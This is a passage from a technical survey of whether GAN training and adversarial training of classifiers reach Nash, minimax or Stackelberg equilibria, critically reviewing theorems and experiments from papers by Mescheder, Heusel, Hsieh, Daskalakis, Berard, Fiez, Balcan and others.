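- Where the curvature conditions leave a flat direction, moving along it gives other equilibria of the same kind.
- Every generator close to the equilibrium one produces items in exactly the region that the data occupy.

If we list the discriminator's weights first, the matrix that governs small disturbances is

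$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2f''(0)\,K_{DD} & f'(0)\,K_{DG} \\ -f'(0)\,K_{DG}^\top & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$K_{DD}$ is the average, over the data, of $\nabla D\, \nabla D^\top$, where $\nabla D$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the discriminator's weights. $K_{DG}$ describes how a change in the generator changes the gradient of the discriminator's objective. The bottom right block is zero because every generator does equally well against a discriminator that always outputs one half. All the damping therefore comes from the discriminator, and it affects the generator only through the interaction between the two.

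This explains what goes wrong in the Dirac-GAN. The gradient of $\psi x$ with respect to $\psi$ is $x$, which is 0 for all the data, so $K_{DD}$ is zero and there is no damping. The fourth assumption also fails, since any change in $\theta$ moves the generator's output off the data. Giving the data and the generator's output a spread of $s$ makes $K_{DD} = s^2$, which is why noise helps. But a small spread helps very little. At $s = 0.1$, the real part of the eigenvalues is only −0.0025, and simultaneous updates converge only if the step size is below 0.02. Mescheder and colleagues think this matters for images, which tend to lie on or near a surface of much lower dimension than the space of possible pixel values.

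Under these assumptions, training does approach a Nash equilibrium, by the same argument as for the ideal GAN. But the realisability assumption already guarantees that the equilibrium exists, and the proof adds only that training returns to it from nearby. Nagarajan and Kolter also give a version for GANs that are not realisable. It requires a discriminator that is linear in its weights and scores 0 on both real and generated items at equilibrium. The generator may fail to match the data, but only in ways that such a discriminator can't detect. This requirement excludes cases like Farnia and Ozdaglar's one-dimensional Gaussian example, where the best discriminator was $|x|$.

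A footnote in the same work treats points where both gradients vanish as equivalent to local Nash equilibria. This equivalence holds for the equilibria in the theorem but not in general, as the previous section's example $-x^2 + 5xy - y^2$ shows.

Mescheder and colleagues can drop the assumption about where nearby generators put their output if they add a gradient penalty. They prove local convergence for a penalty on real items ($R_1$) and for one on generated items ($R_2$). They still assume that the GAN is realisable and that the discriminator can detect any small departure from the data distribution.

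*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to a "relativistic" loss, $f(D(G(z)) - D(x))$, in which the discriminator compares each artificial item with a real one. Huang and colleagues prove that training with this loss and $R_1$ or $R_2$ converges locally, under assumptions similar to those of Mescheder and colleagues. With the relativistic loss alone, training on the Dirac-GAN circles exactly as before, because $D(x) = 0$ for every real item and the loss is therefore $f(\psi\theta)$.

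An experiment by Huang and colleagues shows that a local guarantee may be a poor guide to a whole training run. They used StackedMNIST, a dataset of images that each combine three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 kinds of image. With $R_1$ alone, training diverged early under both the classic and the relativistic loss, although in theory $R_1$ is enough near the equilibrium. Varying the relativistic loss's penalty strength from 0.1 to 100 made no difference. Both losses trained stably once they added $R_2$. Their explanation is that early in training, when generated images look nothing like real ones, a penalty on real images does little to control how the discriminator behaves on generated ones.

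### The two time-scale theorem

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, make the best-known claim about convergence. They say that a GAN converges to a local Nash equilibrium if the discriminator and the generator have suitable separate learning rates. Their theorem allows each player its own loss, so it covers the non-saturating GAN too. It assumes that:

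- both gradients change at a bounded rate as the weights change, which excludes networks with the common ReLU activation (zero for negative inputs, and the input itself for positive ones);
- both learning rates shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that training never runs out of steps, and the generator's rate becomes negligible compared with the discriminator's;
- the noise from random batches averages to zero and has bounded variance, and the weights stay bounded;
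- for each fixed generator $\theta$, the discriminator's gradient dynamics have a stable attractor $\lambda(\theta)$, which varies with $\theta$ at a bounded rate;
- if the discriminator always sits at $\lambda(\theta)$, the generator's gradient dynamics have a stable attractor $\theta^*$.

Training then converges to $(\theta^*, \lambda(\theta^*))$ with probability 1, by a theorem that Borkar proved in 1997. Borkar required attractors that draw in every starting point, so Heusel and colleagues rely on a later extension to local attractors. Intuitively, a slow enough generator barely changes while the discriminator adapts, so the discriminator stays close to $\lambda(\theta)$ throughout.

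The result so far describes where the dynamics settle. The paper then concludes in one sentence that the limit is a local Nash equilibrium because both parts are stable attractors and both gradients vanish there. This doesn't follow, because the last assumption makes $\theta^*$ stable when the discriminator keeps responding, whereas a local Nash equilibrium requires that the generator cannot gain when the discriminator stays fixed.

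The game $-x^2 + 5xy - y^2$ is a counterexample. Let $x$ be the slow, minimising player and $y$ the fast, maximising one. For fixed $x$, the fast player settles at $\lambda(x) = 2.5x$. The slow player then follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 2x - 5\lambda(x) = -10.5x,$$

which converges to 0. All the assumptions hold, so training converges to the origin, which, as the previous section showed, is not a local Nash equilibrium.

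For zero-sum games, the theorem supports convergence to a local minimax point if the curvatures are not degenerate, which is not the result in the paper's title. At $\lambda(\theta)$, small moves of the discriminator no longer change the payoff, so the generator's ordinary gradient equals the gradient of the payoff after the discriminator's response. The generator is therefore descending the leader's objective. This is arguably a better result for someone who wants a good generator, but even this interpretation can fail when the players have separate losses.

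The convergence result also depends heavily on the assumption that $\lambda(\theta)$ exists. In the Dirac-GAN it doesn't, because the discriminator can always improve by making its slope steeper unless $\theta$ is exactly 0. Mescheder and colleagues tried two time scales on the Dirac-GAN and found that they did not help. Heusel and colleagues suggest using weight decay, which penalises large weights, to ensure that the assumption holds. For the Dirac-GAN's discriminator, weight decay is the same as the gradient penalty, $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$, and it does make training converge. This convergence comes from the damping, since the penalised game converges even at equal learning rates.

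The theorem requires the generator's learning rate to be negligible compared with the discriminator's, but it doesn't give specific rates to use in practice. Heusel and colleagues look for a pair of rates that doesn't disturb the discriminator too much, and note that the generator's rate might even be the larger of the two. They also argue that the theorem holds for Adam, a popular optimiser that averages past gradients, if the average squared gradients do not drift over time.

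### Cycles that attract training

In the Dirac-GAN without a penalty, the cycles are fragile, and any damping breaks them. Some games have cycles that pull training in from all around. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, study these for zero-sum games in which:

- the players' weights have no constraints;
- the payoff and its gradient change at bounded rates, and far from the origin the gradient steps don't point outwards;
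- the players see noisy gradients, with errors that average to zero;
- the step sizes shrink to zero, at a rate that still lets training travel any distance.

The results cover gradient descent-ascent with simultaneous steps, alternating steps or several discriminator steps per generator step. They also cover several methods designed to stop cycling. One is the extra-gradient method, in which the players take a trial step, measure the gradients there, then use those gradients to step from their starting point. On the payoff $xy$, which is the Dirac-GAN with the Wasserstein loss, noiseless extra-gradient steps spiral into the equilibrium, while ordinary steps spiral away from it.

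This advantage can vanish if the game changes only slightly. Take

$$\Phi(x, y) = xy + \varepsilon\left(\tfrac{1}{2}y^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}y^4\right),$$

where $x$ minimises, $y$ maximises and $\varepsilon$ is small. For very small steps, $x^2 + y^2$ changes at the rate $2\varepsilon(y^2 - y^4)$. Averaged over a circle of radius $r$, this is $2\varepsilon(r^2/2 - 3r^4/8)$, which is positive if $r^2 < 4/3$ and negative if $r^2 > 4/3$. Training therefore drifts towards a cycle with a radius of about 1.15 from both inside and outside. The only point where both gradients vanish is the origin, so the cycle contains no stationary point, let alone an equilibrium. Hsieh and colleagues prove that if training starts near such an attractor with small enough steps, it converges to it with a probability as close to 1 as desired. Extra-gradient gets trapped in the same way as ordinary gradient steps.

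That game has no Nash equilibrium, so training could not have converged to one. Their second example does have a stable stationary point, at about (0.08, 0.41), but an unstable cycle surrounds it and repels training that approaches from outside. Hsieh and colleagues describe the point as a desirable solution, but its stability does not make it worth reaching. It is not a local Nash equilibrium, because the payoff's second derivative in $y$ there is about 0.37, which puts the maximising player at a local minimum of its own payoff.

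Both examples are small polynomials, chosen to make the cycles visible. Hsieh and colleagues say it is an open question whether such cycles occur in real GANs, and they do not claim that cycles are the main cause of failed training.

### How hard is it to find an equilibrium?

Complexity theory gives reasons to doubt that any algorithm can efficiently avoid these traps in every game. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) considers pairs of strategies from which neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by moving a distance of at most $\delta$. How hard these pairs are to find depends on $\delta$, the payoff's steepest slope $G$, and the fastest rate $L$ at which its gradient changes.

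If $\delta < \varepsilon/G$, every pair qualifies, because no player can gain $\varepsilon$ over such a short distance. If $\delta < \sqrt{2\varepsilon/L}$, a suitable pair always exists, because curvature can contribute at most $L\delta^2/2$ over this distance, which is less than $\varepsilon$. Such a solution is weaker than a local Nash equilibrium. It is essentially an approximate resting point of gradient descent-ascent, where the gradients are nearly zero or point out of the permitted region. For $G = L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the two limits on $\delta$ are 0.01 and about 0.14.

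Daskalakis and colleagues prove that finding even these weak solutions is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, such as computing a Nash equilibrium of a general finite game. No one knows an efficient method for the hardest problems in the class. The hardness proof applies when $\delta$ is at least $\sqrt{\varepsilon/L}$, which is 0.1 in this example.

They also prove a result that doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture. If an algorithm can learn about the game only by querying the payoff and its gradient at chosen points, the number of queries it needs in the worst case grows exponentially with at least one of $1/\varepsilon$, $L$, $G$ and the number of dimensions. For plain minimisation, the number grows only in proportion to $L/\varepsilon$. Minimisation takes fewer queries because every good step lowers the same function, which can't go on forever,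 whereas in a game one player's step can undo the other's progress.

If $\delta$ is comparable to the size of the strategy set, the solution is a global approximate Nash equilibrium. Such an equilibrium may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard.

These results did not directly apply to GANs because the hardness proof used coupled constraints, where the strategies open to one player depend on what the other has chosen. In a GAN, the generator's weights don't limit which weights the discriminator can have. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) gave a simpler and stronger proof but still relied on such constraints.

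Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) closed the gap in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* by proving that finding an approximate resting point is PPAD-hard even when each player freely chooses a point in its own cube $[0,1]^d$. Earlier proofs needed the two players to stay close together. This is hard to arrange in a zero-sum game without linked constraints, because if one player gains by imitating the other, the other gains by escaping. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead build a game in which the players may stay close or move apart. Any solution where the players move apart as intended gives a solution to one PPAD-hard problem, and any other solution gives a solution to a second.

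These are worst-case results about payoffs that researchers built to be hard. If PPAD problems are as hard as people think, no efficient method works for all smooth games, but one may still work for the GANs people train. A theorem that guarantees convergence for GANs therefore has to use some property that not all smooth games have.

### Convergence for very wide networks

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, identify one such property, though it is doubtful that GANs have it. They study games that are "hidden convex-concave". This means that the payoff may be a complicated function of the two networks' weights, but it is convex in the minimising network's outputs and concave in the maximising network's outputs. Write $F$ and $H$ for the outputs of the two networks on their training inputs. The theorem covers payoffs of the form

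$$I_1(F) + I_2(F, H) - I_3(H),$$

where $I_1$ and $I_3$ are strongly convex and $I_2$ is bilinear, meaning linear in each player's outputs when the other's are fixed.

For two-layer networks with smooth activations and suitable random initial weights, alternating gradient descent-ascent provably reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium with high probability. Unlike the local results above, this result doesn't require training to start near the equilibrium. It also bounds the duality gap, so neither player could gain much by switching to any other weights. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required.

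Width makes this possible. A wide enough network can adjust its outputs on the training inputs in any direction by changing its weights slightly. Gradient steps on the weights then act much like steps on the outputs, where the game is convex-concave and therefore easy to solve. This could fail if training moved the weights so far that the network lost this flexibility. Most of the proof shows that the weights never move that far.

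Ignoring constants and logarithms, the required width grows like $n^3/d$, where $n$ is the number of training items and $d$ is the number of values in each item. With 10,000 items of 1,000 values each, that is a billion hidden units.

A standard GAN fails a more basic requirement of the theorem, which is that each network has fixed inputs and the payoff combines their outputs. In a GAN, the discriminator takes the generator's output as its input, so the payoff contains $D(G(z))$. For a fixed discriminator, this term can rise and fall in any pattern as $G(z)$ changes, so it need not be convex. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis mention GANs among their motivating applications, but the coupling between generator and discriminator isn't bilinear unless the discriminator is very simple.

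In a sense, every original GAN is hidden convex-concave, because the ideal game is convex in the generator's distribution and concave in the discriminator's function. But a generator network outputs items, not a probability for every possible item. If there were only a few possible items and the network output their probabilities, a Wasserstein GAN would have the bilinear coupling that the theorem requires.

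It would still lack the strongly convex terms, and adding them can move the equilibrium. In a Dirac-GAN with the Wasserstein loss and all its data at 1, the payoff is $\psi(\theta - 1)$ and the equilibrium is at $\theta = 1$. Adding $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\theta^2$ for the generator and subtracting $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\psi^2$ for the discriminator moves it to $\theta = 1/(1 + \mu^2)$. With $\mu = 1$, the equilibrium is at 0.5. With $\mu = 0.1$, it is at 0.99, but the factor of $1/\mu^3$ in the theorem's bound on the number of steps rises from 1 to 1,000.

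## What do tests on trained GANs find?

To test whether training leaves a GAN at a local Nash equilibrium, researchers have frozen the discriminator to see whether the generator could still improve, and have measured the curvature of each network's loss around its final weights. In almost every case the pair was not at a local Nash equilibrium, even though many of the generators worked well. The experiments date from 2017 to 2020 and used small networks, so they are weak evidence about larger GANs.

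### Freezing the discriminator

Farnia and Ozdaglar trained three kinds of GAN on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Two were Wasserstein GANs, one that keeps the discriminator's weights within fixed limits (WGAN-WC) and one that uses a gradient penalty (WGAN-GP). The third was the original GAN with spectral normalisation (SN-GAN). After 200,000 generator steps, they froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps.

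If the GANs had been at a local Nash equilibrium, small changes to the generator could not have lowered its objective. In all six experiments, the objective fell quickly from the start, and the images lost all their quality.

The falling objective is good evidence against an equilibrium, but the ruined images are not. A Nash equilibrium only requires the discriminator to be a best response to the current generator. Farnia and Ozdaglar expected the images to stay at least as good at an equilibrium because they took the discriminator to be optimal against every generator. In the ideal GAN, the discriminator is constant, so the generator would lose nothing by producing bad images. If the discriminator's scores vary, the generator does best by producing only the highest-scoring images, so one would expect the images to get worse.

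The fall in the objective also gives a lower estimate of the duality gap, apart from sampling error, because the gap includes whatever the generator could gain. Estimating the whole gap would also require freezing the generator and retraining the discriminator. Oliehoek and colleagues did something similar on artificial data when they trained new opponents against finished networks.

A pair can fail the frozen-discriminator test even if it is very close to an equilibrium. Suppose training on the Dirac-GAN stops at $\theta = 0$ and $\psi = 0.01$. With the discriminator frozen, the generator can lower the payoff by about 0.005 by moving to $\theta = -1$, and by about 9.3 by moving to $\theta = -1000$, so the size of the drop depends on how far the generator moves. Farnia and Ozdaglar used the optimisers Adam and RMSprop, which rescale each gradient by its recent size, so their generators could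 have moved far even if the gradients were tiny.

A pair can also fail the test because the game has no Nash equilibrium. In the Gaussian example with data from $N(0, 4)$, even the best possible generator would fail, because it could gain by shifting its output. Something similar may have happened in the experiments. Farnia and Ozdaglar report that the estimated distance between the real and generated data never reached zero, which they attribute to regularisation of the generator. These GANs were therefore apparently not realisable.

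### Letting the discriminator respond

Farnia and Ozdaglar then repeated the test with their proximal objective, which lets the discriminator respond to the generator but adds a penalty for moving, with coefficient $\lambda = 0.1$. For each generator step, the discriminator took 50 Adam steps, always starting from its frozen weights.

This time, the objective did not fall and the images did not get worse in five of the six experiments. In the sixth, WGAN-GP on CelebA, the objective still fell, but only about a third as much as before. Farnia and Ozdaglar conclude that these GANs can reach local proximal equilibria even when they don't reach local Nash equilibria.

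How much this result means depends on the size of the penalty. A lower $\lambda$ makes the test easier to pass, and only one value was tried. In an ideal Wasserstein GAN, the gradient of the discriminator's score is never larger than 1, so the gradients of two such discriminators can differ by at most 2, and the penalty can be at most $\tfrac{0.1}{2} \times 2^2 = 0.2$. If the payoff varies by much more than 0.2, the discriminator can respond almost freely. Passing the test would then suggest that the generator is near a local solution of the min-max problem, which is further from the Nash condition than the word "equilibrium" might suggest.

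They also trained GANs from scratch on the proximal objective. In each round, the discriminator took 20 Adam steps, with a penalty for moving away from where it started the round. The generator then took one step against the updated discriminator. The table gives Inception scores on CIFAR-10.

| GAN | Network size setting | Ordinary training | Proximal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN-WC | 64 | 4.16 | 4.56 |
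| WGAN-WC | 128 | 2.52 | 4.23 |
| SN-GAN | 64 | 5.12 | 5.72 |
| SN-GAN | 128 | 5.62 | 6.12 |

Proximal training scored higher in every row. The bigger WGAN-WC gained the most, but its ordinary training had gone badly, leaving it with a much lower score than the smaller network. The discriminator also took 20 steps for each generator step in proximal training, compared with 5 in ordinary training, so the extra steps, rather than the change in objective, may account for some of the improvement.

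### Measuring curvature

Berard and colleagues tested for local Nash equilibria without further training. At such an equilibrium, each player's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of its loss with respect to its own weights, has no negative eigenvalues. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is too many to store. But multiplying the Hessian by a vector takes little computation, and an algorithm can use these products to find the eigenvalues with the largest absolute values.

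Berard and colleagues computed these leading eigenvalues for each player's Hessian. They did the same for the matrix that governs the joint dynamics, which determines whether training returns to a point after a small disturbance. They studied the non-saturating GAN and WGAN-GP on three datasets:

- 10,000 numbers from a mixture of two Gaussians, with one hidden layer of 100 units in each network;
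- MNIST, with convolutional networks;
- CIFAR-10, with a deeper type of network called a ResNet.

They trained with the extra-gradient method, combined with Adam for the two image datasets. Plain gradient descent was unstable even on the Gaussian mixture. For each GAN, they examined the weights that performed best during training and checked that the joint gradient there was small.

The generator was at a saddle point of its own loss in every case, so it could have lowered that loss while the discriminator stayed fixed. The discriminator seemed to be at a minimum of its loss, except in the non-saturating GAN on CIFAR-10, where it was also at a saddle point. The joint dynamics were still stable in most cases, as in the rotating-saddle example.

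Some of the points were unstable. For instance, when Berard and colleagues trained the non-saturating GAN on CIFAR-10 with ordinary Adam, it ended at a point with eigenvalues of the wrong sign. They kept unstable points in their results because the GANs performed about as well there as at stable ones.

The eigenvalues of the joint dynamics also had large imaginary parts, a sign of rotation around the end point. Berard and colleagues also checked for rotation by measuring the angle between the joint gradient and a straight line from the initial weights to the final ones. If the end point only attracted the weights, the gradient would lie along the line and flip direction at the end point. If the weights only circled, the gradient would be at right angles to the line except close to the end point, where the measured angle would show a characteristic bump. Every GAN they tested had the bump,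 and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 it appeared together with a flip. The rotation seen in the Dirac-GAN therefore also occurs in GANs that generate images, although weights can rotate around a stable point without getting trapped in a cycle.

The results are better evidence that these GANs missed a local Nash equilibrium than that they reached a stable point. A single negative eigenvalue is enough to rule out a local Nash equilibrium, because the generator can lower its loss by following its gradient or, if the gradient is zero, by moving along the corresponding eigenvector. For stability, every eigenvalue of the joint dynamics must have the right sign, and Berard and colleagues computed only the largest, so they could have missed a small one with the wrong sign. For the same reason, a discriminator that seems to be at a minimum may be at a saddle point.

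### Are these points Stackelberg equilibria?

A point that is not a local Nash equilibrium may still be a solution of the sequential game. Fiez and colleagues checked this for very small GANs, with 32 units per hidden layer. They computed the six smallest and six largest eigenvalues of each matrix. This is more informative than computing only the eigenvalues with the largest absolute values, because if the smallest eigenvalue is positive, all of them are.

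In one experiment, the data came from four Gaussian clusters arranged in a diamond, and the generator used the zero-sum loss. After 40,000 batches of ordinary training, the generator matched the data closely and the discriminator was close to its optimal output everywhere. The generator's Hessian had eigenvalues of both signs, so the pair was not at a local Nash equilibrium. But the pair did meet the conditions for a differential Stackelberg equilibrium with the generator as leader, because the discriminator was at a strict local optimum and the Schur complement was positive definite.

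This example is ambiguous because the generator's eigenvalues were nearly zero. They are exactly zero at the equilibrium of a realisable GAN, and some can be slightly negative close to it. In the Dirac-GAN at $\theta = 0$ and $\psi = 0.1$, the generator's second derivative is −0.0025, although there is a Nash equilibrium only 0.1 away. The four-cluster GAN may likewise have been close to a Nash equilibrium. This explanation fits the results of Berard and colleagues less well, because some of the eigenvalues with the largest absolute values in their tests were negative.

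Fiez and colleagues also trained a GAN on eight clusters arranged in a circle, using the non-saturating loss. Ordinary training cycled and gave poor results until the learning rates had decayed, then settled at a point whose eigenvalues suggest a Nash equilibrium. This is the one exception in these studies, and eigenvalues alone cannot confirm it. The networks used ReLU units, whose weights can be rescaled without changing the network's output, so some eigenvalues should be exactly zero. The strict condition that guarantees a local Nash equilibrium therefore cannot hold.

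Fiez and colleagues also trained the eight-cluster GAN with their own method, which accounts for the discriminator's response when updating the generator. The GAN quickly came to match the data well, at a point that appeared to be a Stackelberg equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. So the type of solution a GAN reaches can depend on the training method as well as the game.

### Does a good generator need a Nash equilibrium?

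Berard and colleagues found that their generators produced good samples without reaching a Nash equilibrium, and they ask whether a GAN needs one to perform well. Fedus and colleagues describe GAN training as approaching Nash equilibria along many paths, but their experiments on artificial data measured only how close the generator came to the data. That closeness doesn't show that the generator and discriminator reached an equilibrium, because the generator can match the data perfectly when the pair is far from one. This happens each time the Dirac-GAN passes through $\theta = 0$ while the discriminator's slope is nonzero.

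One test trained GANs on artificial data that followed a Gaussian distribution along a line in a high-dimensional space. It compared the mean and covariance of the generator's output with those of the true distribution, which was known. For the non-saturating GAN, the match after 200,000 generator steps could get worse as the number of dimensions rose. Gradient penalties on the discriminator improved the match. The non-saturating GAN also did worse with 100 discriminator steps per generator step than with 1, 5 or 10, which suggests that a faster discriminator is not always better in practice. This result doesn't contradict the theorem that a fast enough discriminator makes strict local minimax points stable, because the theorem covers only very small steps near such a point.

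*Combating Mode Collapse in GAN training* (Durall, Chatzimichailidis and colleagues, 2020) gives more direct evidence on how equilibrium and performance are related. The researchers estimated the whole distribution of Hessian eigenvalues, not just the largest ones, by combining many products of the Hessian with vectors into a smoothed histogram. For a non-saturating GAN on MNIST, they found the generator at a saddle point and the discriminator at a sharp minimum, much as Berard and colleagues had. The smoothing blurs eigenvalues close to zero, so the result for the discriminator is again less certain than for the generator.

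Durall and colleagues also followed the largest eigenvalues during training on MNIST and three similar datasets (Japanese characters, clothing, and handwritten letters and digits). After about 25 passes through the data, the eigenvalues of both networks began to grow, the Inception score fell, and the generator produced fewer and fewer kinds of image. They then changed the optimiser to ignore the part of each gradient along the directions of sharpest curvature. With this change, the GAN did not collapse on MNIST, and its average score over training rose from 4.30 to 7.14. The reported averages rose on the other datasets too. For the letters and digits, however, the published average (8.53) is higher than the maximum (7.67), so at least one of them must be wrong.

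The generator was at a saddle point throughout training with both optimisers, so neither GAN reached a local Nash equilibrium. Missing the equilibrium cannot explain why one GAN collapsed while the other kept producing varied digits. The size of the eigenvalues tracked the collapse much better than their signs did.

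## Is adversarial training of a classifier an equilibrium?

Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify it. Adversarial training is meant to prevent this. For each training image, an attacker searches for the change, within a size limit, that most raises the classifier's loss. The classifier then learns from the altered image with its original label. As in a GAN, one player minimises what the other maximises.

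Let $f_\theta$ be a classifier with weights $\theta$, $\ell$ its loss, and $\delta$ a change to the input $x$ of size at most $\varepsilon$. The usual objective, which Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, credit to Madry and colleagues (2018), is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x, y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x + \delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

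On CIFAR-10 the limit is typically 8/255, so no colour value can change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker chooses a separate $\delta$ for each item after seeing $\theta$. Jin and colleagues therefore count adversarial training, like GANs, as a sequential game, in which the classifier moves first. Its solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium. This order makes sense because an attacker can study a finished classifier before attacking it.

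For a Nash equilibrium, the attacker needs a strategy that stays fixed while the classifier changes. That strategy is a rule $\delta(x, y)$ that specifies how to alter each item. The rule and the classifier are in equilibrium if no other rule would raise the loss and no other classifier would lower it on the altered items.

### A game with three points

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. Half of the items are labelled negative and sit at 0. The other half are labelled positive, split evenly between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any item by up to 1. Classifier $f_1$ classifies an item as positive if it is below −1/2, and $f_2$ does so if it is above 1/2.

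Both classifiers call an item at 0 negative, so the attacker should move all the positive items there. It can move the negative items to either side, but each side fools only one classifier. The error rates are:

| | Negative items move to −1 | Negative items move to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 1 | 1/2 |
| $f_2$ | 1/2 | 1 |

This game is matching pennies with different payoffs. It has no pure equilibrium, but if each player chooses by tossing a fair coin, the error rate is 3/4 and neither can improve on it alone. This holds even if the attacker knows the classifier's probabilities, as long as the attacker doesn't know how the classifier's coin landed.

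The lack of a pure equilibrium depends on the classifier having only these two options. If it could also call everything positive, it would be wrong half the time whatever the attacker does. Any classifier is wrong half the time if the attacker puts every item at 0, so these two strategies form a pure Nash equilibrium with an error rate of 1/2.

*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) proves that a Nash equilibrium exists for two classes if the payoff is the error rate and the classifier can assign any label to any region of the input space. A network with a fixed architecture cannot do this, so the theorem does not cover it. The paper leaves open whether the result extends to more than two classes. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) extends the two-class results to a broad range of surrogate losses, the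 smoother losses used in place of the error rate during training.

### Mixtures of classifiers

Meunier and colleagues' theorem shows that min-max equals max-min even for fixed architectures, provided both players can randomise. The classifier chooses a probability distribution over weights, and the attacker can move each item to a random place within the limit. The loss must also lie between 0 and some fixed maximum and be upper semicontinuous in the input, which means that it can jump up at a point but not down.

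The attacker always has an optimal strategy, but the classifier may only be able to approach one, so the theorem guarantees approximate equilibria, as close to exact as desired. An exact equilibrium exists if the classifier can reach its optimum, for example when there are finitely many classifiers to mix. For two classes and a continuous network, the error rate meets the theorem's assumptions if a score exactly on the boundary counts as an error. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, has no maximum unless something limits how confident the network can be.

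Ordinary adversarial training produces one network rather than a mixture. Meunier and colleagues also trained mixtures of up to four networks on CIFAR-10, and report that these beat standard adversarial training by more than one percentage point under attack. Training two networks took about four times as long as standard training, and they caution that the experiments took too much computation to support precise conclusions.

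Another approach is to make the game finite. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) lists known attacks and defences and solves the resulting zero-sum game by linear programming. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the attacker and the defender each choose between defended and undefended models. On CIFAR-10 the result is a pure equilibrium in which both choose a defended model and accuracy under attack is 70.53%. In another case the equilibrium is mixed, and the defender uses an undefended model 21.53% of the time. These are equilibria only among the listed options, so an attack outside the list could do better.

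### An attacker who pays for each change

The best-known negative result comes from Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They prove that there is no pure Nash equilibrium under these assumptions:

- there are two classes, and both can occur anywhere in the input space;
- the classifier is the sign of any continuous function;
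- the attacker maximises the error rate minus a cost, which is proportional either to the share of items it moves or to the average distance it moves them.

An attacker penalized for changing items moves only those it can get misclassified. It moves positive items near the boundary to the other side, or onto the boundary if the penalty grows with distance. This leaves a strip on the positive side with no positive items, so the classifier's best response is to label the strip negative. Once it does, the old attack is no longer the best one.

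This argument depends on penalising the attacker for moving items. Suppose that the two classes are equally common and follow bell curves of the same width, centred at −2 and 2, and that the attacker can move items by 1 without penalty. It can then shift each whole class by 1 towards the other, even where this changes no prediction. The curves are now centred at −1 and 1, the best boundary is still at 0, and this attack and boundary form a Nash equilibrium. Pinot and colleagues call this equilibrium trivial and an attacker without penalties unrealistic. But the standard objective has no such penalty, so their theorem does not show that standard adversarial training lacks a pure equilibrium.

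They also prove that, with the cost, a mixture can beat any single classifier. The mixture uses the original classifier most of the time and, a small fraction of the time, a second classifier that is the best response to the best attack on the first.

### Best responses that cycle

If the attacker in the bell-curve example could move items by more than 2, pushing by the full amount would swap the two classes. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies this case for a linear classifier with two classes, labelled $y = \pm 1$. The classifier's loss is $\max(0, 1 - y\,w^\top x)$ plus a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$. Each feature has opposite means in the two classes and is independent of the other features given the label. The paper calls a feature non-robust if the attacker's limit is at least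 as large as the size of the feature's mean.

For example, suppose the only feature is $x = y$, the limit is 2, and $\lambda = 10$. The attacker can then change the feature to anything from $-y$ to $3y$. If the players take turns choosing best responses, they cycle between the first two rows of the table.

| Classifier's weight $w$ | Attacker's response | Altered feature | Classifier's next weight |
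|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $-2y$ | $-y$ | −0.1 |
| −0.1 | $+2y$ | $3y$ | 0.3 |
| 0 | $-y$ (all attacks do equally well) | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, for instance, the classifier minimises $1 + w + 5w^2$ on the altered items, which gives $w = -0.1$. The last row is a Nash equilibrium. The attacker moves items by only half its limit, just enough to make the feature useless, and the classifier ignores the feature.

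Balcan and colleagues prove that every game of this kind has a pure Nash equilibrium, and that all of its equilibria have the same classifier, which gives non-robust features zero weight. They also prove that alternating best responses fail to converge for certain data. In that theorem, one robust feature matches the label with some fixed probability, and there are many weak features whose means are less than half the attacker's limit. The variances must be bounded, and both $\lambda$ and the number of weak features must be large enough.

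In a test on such data with 2,000 features, alternating training produced a classifier that labelled every unaltered item correctly but no altered ones. Minimising the worst-case loss directly produced one that was right 70% of the time on both, which is how often the robust feature matched the label.

The theorem assumes that the classifier finds its best response before the attacker moves again, but the usual method, as Meunier and colleagues describe it, finds new attacks before every gradient step. In the one-feature game, small changes in $w$ don't change the attacker's best response unless $w = 0$. A gradient step against the current attack is therefore also a gradient step on the worst-case loss, which is lowest at $w = 0$. With a step size of 0.01, $w$ ends up fluctuating between about −0.01 and 0.03 rather than between −0.1 and 0.3.

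An experiment by Balcan and colleagues on distinguishing handwritten zeros from ones fits this explanation. With one gradient step per attack, adversarial training was about as robust as minimising the worst-case loss directly. With two steps, its accuracy under attack fell by about 10%, and with three, by almost 20%.

### Is the game really zero-sum?

Adversarial training aims to reduce errors, but the error rate jumps as the weights change, so it gives no useful gradient. Developers therefore use a surrogate such as cross-entropy for both players. The game is still zero-sum, but in cross-entropy rather than errors.

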